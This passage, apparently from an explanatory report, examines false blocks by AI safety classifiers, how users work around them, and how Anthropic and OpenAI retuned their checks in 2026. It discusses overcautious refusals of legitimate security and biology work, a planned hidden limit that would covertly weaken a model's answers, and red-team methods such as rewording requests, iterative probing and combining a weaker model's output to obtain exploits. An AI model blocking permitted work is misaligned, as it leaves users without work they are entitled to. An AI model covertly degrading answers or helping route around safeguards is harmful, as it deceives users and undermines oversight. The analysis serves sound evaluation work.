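A hospital or a software company choosing a model needs to know how often the check will interrupt its own work, and what protection it gets in return. That requires separate rates for each field. The following figures are invented for illustration:

| Field | Share of requests and of sessions | Harmless requests blocked | Sessions with a wrong block | Recall |
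|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 3% | 40% | 75% | 99% |
| Cybersecurity | 5% | 5% | 20% | 95% |
| Everything else | 92% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 90% |

Across all fields, this check would interrupt 3.3% of sessions and block about 1.5% of harmless requests. A company could truthfully advertise a rate under 5%, even though three-quarters of biology sessions would have at least one wrong block. The rate per request measures how precise the check is, and the rate per session measures how many pieces of work it interrupts. Buyers would also need to know what happens after a block, because at the same 5% rate, short delays are a smaller problem than stopped jobs.

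Recall belongs in the same table because a company can achieve almost any false positive rate by giving up enough protection. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that the model had complied with none of the harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks in an outside partner's test, which implies 100% recall on that test. But the test covered only one field, while the figure of under 5% covered all of them, so the two figures can't show the trade-off for cybersecurity or for all fields together. The Claude Sonnet 5 system card comes closer, reporting that in cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones.

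Companies have to estimate recall partly from simulated attacks, and they should say which attacks they used. Anthropic already has most of what it needs to measure false positives. It keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to find and reduce wrong blocks, so its staff could label a sample from each field and publish the rates. The same retention rule has made independent measurement harder. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the private questions.

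## How people get around checks that interrupt them

A buyer can learn from a published rate how often a check will interrupt people, but not how they will react. Psychologists had studied how people react to alarms for decades before anyone used classifiers as safety checks for chatbots.

### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond slowly to an alarm, or to ignore it, after many false ones. Researchers usually credit the idea to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who wrote the 1984 book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms*. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called the neglect of an automated system "disuse" and wrote that false alarms commonly cause it. They argued that designers often choose the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate, which is how often the danger occurs.

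*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested how people's responses to an alarm depend on how often it is correct. Students ran a simulated chemical plant, where they ordered supplies while an alarm warned them about faulty products. The alarm always caught 80% of the faulty products and went off for 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied how common the faults were, so that between 10% and 90% of alarms were correct, depending on the group. When 10% were correct, participants acted on only about 16% of alarms by the second half of the experiment. When 70% or more were correct, they acted on nearly all of them.

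Ignoring the alarms was a sensible choice in this game. Participants gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one. When 10% of alarms were correct, someone who ignored them all would gain an average of 1.6 points per alarm, while someone who obeyed them all would lose 1.6. In a real plant, ignoring alarms could be disastrous because a missed fault might do far more harm than a false alarm.

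The effect almost disappeared in a second experiment, where participants could check an alarm against the plant's readings in about eight seconds. Even when 90% of alarms were false, most people checked nearly all of them. This took time away from their other task. In groups where half or fewer of the alarms were correct, participants completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Lengthening each check to 14 seconds changed little, but adding another task affected the result.

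Evidence from real workplaces is less clear. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might get too close. Of these, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts didn't miss true ones or respond late to them more often. Controllers often acted before the alert, so they evidently weren't relying on it alone. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that studies of collision warnings have produced mixed results on whether more false alarms make drivers less likely to comply. People seem most likely to ignore warnings when they are busy and have no easy way to tell which ones are real.

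### How programmers respond to permission prompts

The permission prompts that auto mode replaced in Claude Code are more like alarms than blocks, because the user can continue with one click. Data on these prompts therefore show how people respond to interruptions, but are only indirect evidence about overrefusal, where the user can't click to continue.

When it made auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic published these figures:

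| What Anthropic counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Agent's plans that users approved | 61% |
| Active command-line users who had written an allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that began with permissions bypassed | 25% |

The high approval rate for prompts doesn't prove that people were careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, somebody who judged every prompt perfectly would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic compares approval rates for prompts and plans to suggest that people pay more attention to plans. They probably do, but they also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as preferring a different design.

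The settings are better evidence of fatigue, because a user who writes an allow-rule has chosen not to see certain prompts again. Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly the same in practice. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. In the first case, almost everyone with a rule has a very broad one. In the second, about half do, or roughly a quarter of all users. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

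The 62% includes anyone who had ever clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. The 25% is a better guide to how much work went ahead without prompts, though it leaves out sessions in which the user switched prompts off later.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About a third of survey respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth said they approved them by default. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of working faster. Still, 77% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others.

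Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. A "don't ask again" button makes this mistake easy, since a tired user can approve every later request of the same kind with one click. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says such options reduce fatigue but "silently" widen what the system trusts.

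Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same. The figure was 70% among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among the rest. This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both whether they hear of problems and how many actions they approve. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people have trouble noticing their own inattention.

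Some people who switch prompts off have their files damaged. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributes 80 of them partly to automatic approval. In 31 cases, the user got a prompt that showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. These numbers don't measure how risky automatic approval is, because people don't report sessions that went well. A prompt also might not have prevented the damage, since the user might have approved the command anyway.

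### The experiment with planted commands

To find out how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew that they were taking part in a coding study and that somebody was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. Anthropic also tested the auto mode classifier on the same commands:

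| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier stopped but only 5% of those it missed, so adding their decisions to the classifier's would have stopped only six more.

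Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline fits the cry-wolf effect, although the people who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. But testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, which fatigue from that session can't explain. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from earlier work, failed to understand the commands or seen no reason to care.

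The testers had little reason to care, because none of their own code or data was at risk in the test environment. A programmer might approve a command that would wipe a disposable machine but stop the same command at work. But knowing that somebody was evaluating them may have made the testers more careful than usual.

Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it used the result to justify a change it wanted to make. The classifier handles clearly dangerous commands better than ambiguous ones, where Ji and colleagues found that it missed most unsafe actions. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in these sessions.

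Anthropic avoided the problem of artificial stakes by comparing real sessions. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing.

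People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

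One likely reason is that 39% of the actions went too far, so paying attention was often worthwhile. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, faced one dangerous command in a session that could include dozens of harmless ones. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, and nobody had to answer more than 18. The two results are compatible, but neither shows how often people catch mistakes in general.

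In a second group, a model handled eight harmless actions itself and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time. A check can flag every problem and still lose nearly half its protection when it leaves the decision to a person. Claude Code carries a similar risk when it returns to manual approvals after repeated blocks, especially if the user is annoyed by then.

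Yan let a third group set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. Participants set 81% of the rules to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". Their rate of blocking overreach was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed every action. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Broad exemptions caused few of the failures in this experiment, but participants supervised only 18 actions, so they had much less reason to write exemptions than programmers who face hundreds of prompts.

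### Which workarounds keep the action within reach of the check

For safety, an important difference between workarounds is whether the action still reaches the check:

| Workaround | Does the action still reach the check? |
|---|---|
| Approving without reading | The prompt appears, but nobody judges the action |
| Writing a broad exemption | No, if the exemption covers it |
| Rewording the request | Yes, in its new form |
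| Retrying on a weaker model | Usually, though the checks may be different |
| Moving to another provider | No, but it may reach the new provider's checks |
| Moving to an open-weight model | No, unless whoever runs the model adds a check |

Approving prompts without reading them is the hardest workaround to detect, because the record looks the same as it would after a careful review. A company that counted every approved prompt as a reviewed action would overestimate its protection. A classifier running alongside the prompts would still check each action, even if the user hadn't read the prompt.

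A broad exemption removes even that protection if it also applies to the classifier. Auto mode therefore sets aside the broadest allow-rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who insists on one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, and in either case the classifier no longer checks it.

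Cautious users sometimes leave auto mode too. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who returns to checking each call by hand when working on live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends personal review for such high-stakes changes. An engineer who chooses to inspect a few risky actions is probably paying more attention than a tester clicking through dozens of routine ones, so the results of the planted-command experiment may not apply here.

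When a user rewords a blocked request, the company can still see it and compare the two versions to find wrong blocks. An innocent user who explains the purpose more clearly may give the classifier context it lacked. But an attacker can also keep rewording a request to get it past the classifier, as social media users do when they replace banned words with coded language. The company therefore can't assume that a reworded request was harmless just because it eventually passed.

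Retrying on a weaker model usually reduces protection less than other workarounds, because the weaker model contains less knowledge that could be dangerous and the company can still run checks on it. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer this officially, Anthropic through Fable 5's fallback to Opus and OpenAI by letting users retry with Luna. If the weaker model isn't good enough for the job, the user still has a reason to go elsewhere.

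Once the user moves to another provider, the first company can no longer check the work in real time or review it later. It also can't tell whether the user gave up or got the answer somewhere else. An open-weight model may have no outside check, although a company that hosts the model for customers can add one.

### Whether refusals make people reword or leave

People can't click through a refusal, so anyone who still wants the answer has to reword the request, try something else or give up. Recent evidence that they do this is much more limited than the evidence on permission prompts, and most of it comes from opinions or individual cases.

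*Let Them Down Easy!* measured 480 participants' frustration and willingness to use a model again across 3,840 rated responses. Partial compliance, which gives general information without usable detail, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The form of a refusal may therefore affect whether people stay, but the study measured only what participants said they would do. The partial answers were also deliberately vague, with no notice that anything was missing. A user who mistook one for a full answer would have the same problem as with Fable 5's planned hidden safeguards.

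*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that when a chatbot repeated the same refusal word for word, the conversation reached a dead end and the user either escalated or stopped. The paper covers emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, so its findings may not apply to a programmer or biologist trying to finish a job.

The clearest accounts of people switching models after a check interrupts them come from computer security. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in their own product. Claude Code found one that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped the work before the fix was finished. The engineer eventually used open-weight models, including GLM 5.3, to confirm the problem, fix it and verify the result.

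*Open models open harnesses open security*, a letter from a team at the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar experience. The team asked Claude Code, with Fable 5, and OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol, to review the security of its own open-source project. One stopped early and the other proposed switching to a less capable model, so the team changed tools. When two leading providers block the same work, switching between them doesn't help, and an open-weight model becomes the obvious alternative. Hugging Face also switched to an open-weight model during the break-in that Bianco describes.

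Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (July 2026) reported that some security researchers were leaving American models for open ones, including Chinese models. Unlike the permission-prompt data, these accounts show that a refusal can cause someone to leave, but they don't show how often that happens. People who leave in anger are more likely to write about it than people who reword a message and carry on, and checks block security work more often than most other work. To estimate the effect of refusals, a company would have to compare what blocked users did next with what similar users did when the check let them through.

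Security professionals can apply to Anthropic for an exemption. According to the ./techtipsy engineer, applicants must wait several business days, show an identity document and give up any special arrangement that limits how long Anthropic keeps their data, with no guarantee of approval. Switching to another model was easier for a one-line fix.

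## How AI companies have tightened and loosened their thresholds

A company can respond to complaints about wrong blocks by changing the safety check. Anthropic, for example, changed Claude Fable 5's safety checks five times in the five months after launch and published figures for most of the changes.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | What it reported about blocks | What it reported about protection |
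|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launched Fable 5 with a wide safety margin | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | Results of tests by simulated attackers |
| 11 June | Made a hidden limit on AI-development requests visible | A warning of more false positives | No figure |
| 1 July | Brought Fable 5 back from a suspension with a stricter classifier | More flags on routine coding, with no rate | Over 99% of attempts with one reported technique blocked |
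| 7 August | Narrowed the biology check | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful content |
| 1 September | Narrowed the cybersecurity check in Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session | Recall on a test set and results of new attack tests |
| 9 November | Released Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | Safeguards described as equally robust |

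When Anthropic tightened the check in July, it said how often the new classifier would stop one attack but not how many more harmless requests it would block. In August it published the fall in blocks but no figure for recall. It gave detailed figures on both only for the September change.

### Complaints about Claude Opus 4.7

Users complained about mistaken blocks before Fable 5. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with classifiers that blocked high-risk cybersecurity requests, and said it would use the experience to prepare for a broad release of more capable models. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reports that users filed more than 30 complaints that month on Claude Code's public issue tracker about harmless content flagged as policy violations. The blocked material included prompts in Russian, structural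 biology tasks and exercises from a cybersecurity course. The API still blocked some users whom Anthropic had exempted from the cybersecurity check.

These reports don't give a rate. Their number had risen sharply since October 2025, but Claude Code may also have gained users in that time. The clearest sign of a stricter check comes from Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, Cursor replied that Opus 4.7 had noticeably stricter filters than Opus 4.6 and was producing many false positives on legitimate code. It advised the user to try another model, such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6. A company that sells through such tools can lose business quickly, because users can switch to a rival's model within seconds.

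### The safety margin at launch

Anthropic therefore knew that strict cybersecurity checks would annoy legitimate users, but it made Fable 5's checks even stricter. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says the company did this to release the model quickly and safely. The Fable 5 *System Card* (2026) adds that Anthropic put the classifiers' coverage and robustness ahead of their precision so that it could launch sooner, and planned to improve precision afterwards.

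The safety margin was much larger than at any earlier launch, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A wide margin catches more disguised requests and limits what people gain from small bypasses. Suppose harmful cybersecurity requests score 0.60 or more and the check blocks everything above 0.30. A trick that lowers every score by 0.20 would let through requests that normally score up to 0.50, all of which are probably harmless. If the threshold were 0.50, it would let through requests that normally score up to 0.70, including some harmful ones.

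In a post that accompanied Fable 5's return in July, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories. "Dual use" means the same skill can help attackers or defenders.

| Category | Examples | What the check should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power grid | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
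| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, responding to a break-in | Allow, apart from some wrong blocks |

The safety margin includes much of the low-risk category and some of the benign one. In the high-risk category, the same action can be ordinary work or a crime, depending on whether the system's owner has agreed to it. The text of a request rarely proves that the owner agreed, so even a much better classifier would still block some professionals or help some criminals.

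At launch, the margin covered defenders' everyday work. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the security training organisation SANS Institute, told CSO that Fable 5 automatically rerouted routine tasks in incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic later listed incident response as benign, so at least some of these blocks were errors by its own rules.

### Whether an early release was worth the wrong blocks

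Anthropic defends the launch by comparing broad blocks with a delay of weeks or months. The timing supports its estimate, since the improved biology classifier arrived 59 days after Fable 5. If Anthropic had waited, biologists would have spent those 59 days using Opus 4.8, which answered most of their questions anyway, and people in other fields would have gone without Fable 5. By this comparison, the early release helped many people and harmed biologists only a little, though late blocks did waste some of their work.

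The AI researcher Nathan Lambert and others objected far more strongly to Anthropic's hidden limit on requests about developing frontier language models than to its visible cybersecurity and biology filters. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert called the visible filters potentially frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic had the right to impose them and was being consistent. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, thought the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch" and hoped the company would tune them.

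Critics replied to Anthropic that broad blocks also determine who benefits from a new model. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while undermining others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead an effort at Anthropic to build an AI scientist, warned that concentrating such capabilities would slow science. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) includes these reactions along with Karpathy's. Comparing the blocks with a delayed release doesn't settle this objection, because Anthropic's own researchers would have had the model either way.

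### Making the hidden limit visible

According to the system card passage quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the hidden limit would have weakened Fable 5's answers by changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or slightly adjusting its trained parameters. Anthropic replaced the limit with a visible fallback within two days.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. The company said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and ship it quickly with very few false positives. It called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

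Probing works because each visible block gives an attacker information. An attacker who sees that a request was blocked can change one detail and try again. A weak answer reveals less, because the attacker can't tell whether the model was limited or just bad at the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes tests in which an automated attacker gets up to 400 attempts, learns when the system has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. A visible check needs a wider margin to withstand this kind of probing, so it stops more harmless requests.

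An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. By Anthropic's estimate, the hidden version affected only about 0.03% of traffic, so mainly AI developers would notice an increase.

The claim that the hidden limit had very few false positives was also hard for outsiders to check, because users can't report a block they don't know about. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to stop blocking this category altogether.

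### The suspension and the stricter classifier

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals anywhere from using the models. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Every harmless request to Fable 5 failed for 19 days, until the model returned on 1 July.

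Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work inside the safety margin, and that several less capable models could do the same things. It still worked closely with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that this classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It didn't say how much more often, although coding is one of the model's main uses.

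If Anthropic was right about the risk, the cost formula gives little reason to block these requests. A miss that gives an attacker nothing new does almost no harm, so preventing it doesn't justify many wrong blocks. But Anthropic had just lost nearly three weeks of sales to a suspension over a miss. A company in that position may tighten a check to avoid another suspension, even when it thinks the blocked behaviour is harmless. The government may also have judged the risk differently, and the public account of the episode comes mainly from Anthropic.

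Anthropic then proposed a scale for the severity of bypasses, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how far a bypass takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others can find it. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other three factors. Based on Anthropic's description, the June bypass would probably have scored at or near 0.

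A shared scale could keep a minor bypass from triggering a broad tightening by giving governments and companies a common way to decide which findings need an urgent response. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that would have rated its own problem as minor. It drafted the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and asked for outside criticism.

### Three rounds of loosening

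A company can reduce wrong blocks by moving the threshold or improving the classifier. Anthropic also changed the written rules. If the rules no longer treat a kind of request as risky, blocks fall even if the classifier is no better at telling attackers from defenders.

The August biology update seems to have combined three changes. Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company on its more detailed rules, then retrained the classifier. Its diagram of the update also shows the boundary for blocking further from the clearly harmless requests, which means a smaller safety margin. Outsiders can't separate the effects of these changes without a recall figure.

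Anthropic has described the 85% drop in two ways. In August, it reported a drop in all biology-related fallbacks across its products. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its September announcement, described a drop in how often the safeguards fire on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The September measure counts only wrong blocks, while the August measure also includes correct ones and so would also fall if the check missed more harmful requests.

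The September figure has a similar problem. The announcement describes it once as 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and once as an average of around 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session. Part of the drop came from a new rule that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write. The check still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers often have only the compiled program while defenders usually have the source. Blocking a search of source code could be a correct decision under the old rules but is a false positive under the new ones. The announcement doesn't separate the effect of the new rule from that of a more precise classifier.

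Anthropic published much more evidence about protection this time. The Fable 5.1 system card reports that the classifiers caught essentially all the harmful requests in a cybersecurity test. They blocked far fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's classifiers, but more than Opus 5's and Sonnet 5's. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against the automated attacker with 400 attempts.

Outside testers also had little success. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get working exploits, and never got a complete one from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it got one by also using a weaker model, which supplied the critical steps and sometimes assembled pieces that Fable 5.1 had written in response to harmless-looking requests. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on only 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

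These results are good evidence that the check became more precise without losing much protection, but the recall test is saturated, so it can't detect a small loss. Anthropic also measured recall against its current rules, so a source-code search that helps an attacker no longer counts as a miss. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than its predecessor, which suggests that the company relied more on new rules and a better classifier than on a looser threshold.

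Anthropic released the next version, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), early tests in the company's chat, coding and office-work products showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If the count included only these two kinds of block, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%). Pogorelec reports that Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but gives no recall figure and doesn't explain what changed.

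If the reductions multiplied, Fable 5.2 would make 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% as many cybersecurity blocks as Fable 5 and 0.15 × 0.6 = 9% as many biology blocks. These are rough estimates because Anthropic counted different things each time. The September baseline was Fable 5's "previous safeguards", which probably included the stricter July classifier, so part of the later drop in cybersecurity blocks may have reversed the July increase.

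### OpenAI's changes to Codex

OpenAI made a similarly cautious choice in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, which activated extra safeguards. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out. The decision works like a safety margin for a whole model, so if OpenAI overestimated the model's abilities, some of the resulting blocks didn't protect anyone.

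On the same day, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that while the company calibrated the new monitors, they might affect developers and security professionals. Citing OpenAI's developer documentation, Vaughan writes in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* that Codex sends high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model, or hides the response and warns the user about suspicious activity on the account. Vaughan found at least ten substantial complaints about false positives on Codex's issue tracker between April and July 2026, from people doing system administration, maintaining their own code or defending networks.

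Vaughan suspects that the classifier reacts to security words such as "token" and "payload" and becomes more likely to flag a session as they build up. That would fit many of the complaints, but it is a guess based on users' reports, and OpenAI may have designed the check differently.

Codex also has an automatic reviewer called Guardian, a language model that judges the agent's actions much as Claude Code's auto mode does. On 9 July OpenAI released a version with new instructions for Guardian. According to Vaughan, Guardian then began to treat ordinary uploads of code to a user's own private repository as attempts to steal data. Four days later, OpenAI restored the old policy. In the release note, which Vaughan quotes, OpenAI attributed the reversal to a "prompting regression", meaning that the new instructions had made the reviewer worse. The note does not specify which actions Guardian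 had blocked or how often.

OpenAI could reverse the change quickly because it had only altered a text prompt. Anthropic needed about two months to rewrite its biology rules, produce training data and retrain the classifier. But a prompt is easy to get wrong, because a few new sentences can change decisions about actions the writer never considered. Vaughan argues that no set of tests can guarantee that a new prompt is better in every case. Still, uploading code is one of a coding agent's most common actions, so a test on a few thousand ordinary actions, like the 10,000 Anthropic used for auto mode, would probably have caught an error this broad.

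### Pressures in both directions

Customers and competitors mostly push companies to block less. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safety interventions. This is direct evidence that companies can lose business by wrongly blocking requests, but Perla gave no figures, the users had other reasons too, and a routing company benefits when customers want several models.

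Axios saw Fable 5.1's lower costs, new privacy options and fewer interventions as ways to keep customers. Anthropic released the model shortly before OpenAI's Astra, and observers expected Anthropic to file for a stock market listing that month. Any of this could have encouraged the company to loosen its checks. But it had promised in June to reduce false positives, before it could know how many customers would complain, so the timing alone doesn't show that commercial pressure caused the change.

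In June, governments and reported bypasses pushed toward tighter checks. One report led to a suspension within three days of launch, whereas customer complaints accumulated over months. Researchers who find bypasses give companies a reason to tighten their checks, while those who couldn't use Fable 5 for their own work demanded fewer or more visible limits. Anthropic now pays for reports of bypasses or takes them through formal channels, including a programme on the bug-reporting site HackerOne, so it may find more bypasses before they become public.

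### Different thresholds for different users

A trusted-access programme lets approved users make requests that the check would block from anyone else. This can reduce wrong blocks without loosening the check for the public, because the probability that a request is harmful depends on who is asking. Suppose that allowing a harmful request does as much harm as 999 wrong blocks, so the check should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If 1 in 100 requests from the public for help with an exploit is malicious, the check should block them all. If vetting reduces that to 1 in 10,000 among approved users, the check should allow their requests.

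OpenAI began testing such a programme in February, with access based on identity and trust. Anthropic's was open to users of its Opus and Sonnet models, and since October it has also covered Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
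| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 people | None |

Some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, are off limits in every tier. The lowest tier includes incident response and malware analysis, which Anthropic had listed in July as benign work that Fable 5's classifiers weren't meant to block. Their inclusion suggests that the ordinary check still interrupts this work often enough for professionals to need an exemption.

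Applicants have to provide personal information and spend time applying. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation has to meet security requirements and, for Red Team Access, also supply evidence such as professional certifications or a test report. Because applicants have to identify themselves, an anonymous researcher can't get access, however good their reasons. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares this to the rules that make banks identify a customer before opening an account.

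Even a two-day wait is too long for someone who is blocked while responding to a break-in, so a security team needs to apply before an emergency. OpenAI's applicants may wait longer. Vaughan reports that several users described waiting weeks, and that one complained that false positives blocked the verification process itself.

Companies also want records of what approved users do, since vetting can fail and approved accounts might be stolen. In the spring, organisations whose contracts prevented Anthropic from storing their data couldn't join, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*. By the summer, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* let business customers using the programming interface create a separate workspace with storage switched on. The October rules still require storage by default but allow some organisations an exemption.

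Ordinary users of Fable 5 faced a similar condition: all traffic was stored for 30 days. Hao (2026), in *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 With Guardrails for Cybersecurity and Biology*, advised security chiefs to review this storage because employees might submit sensitive information. In September, Anthropic responded to such concerns by announcing a system that will keep the data in the customer's own cloud storage and, by default, leave any human review to the customer. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no storage, which removes some of the evidence Anthropic would need to find misuse or wrongly blocked requests afterwards.

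Anthropic warns that approved users may still be wrongly blocked during permitted work, and in July it acknowledged that it would sometimes reject eligible applicants by mistake. The cybersecurity programme also leaves the biology check unchanged. Life scientists need a separate programme, which Anthropic developed with the US government. It had only just enrolled its first participants when Fable 5.1 came out.

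## What platform moderation shows about automatic removal

Social media companies have been adjusting thresholds for much longer than AI companies. Some of them also publish how many posts they remove, how often users appeal and how many posts they restore. Their checks screen posts from people instead of output from an AI model, but they also have to decide quickly and will sometimes block something harmless.

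### How a platform moderates at speed

A large platform can score each post at upload and compare the score with two thresholds, say 0.95 and 0.60. The software automatically removes posts that score above 0.95, and a human reviewer decides on those between 0.60 and 0.95. Posts below 0.60 stay up unless somebody reports them. This is a cascade with a person as the second stage. People are often better at judging context, but they are slow, so the company can make the middle band only as wide as its reviewers can handle.

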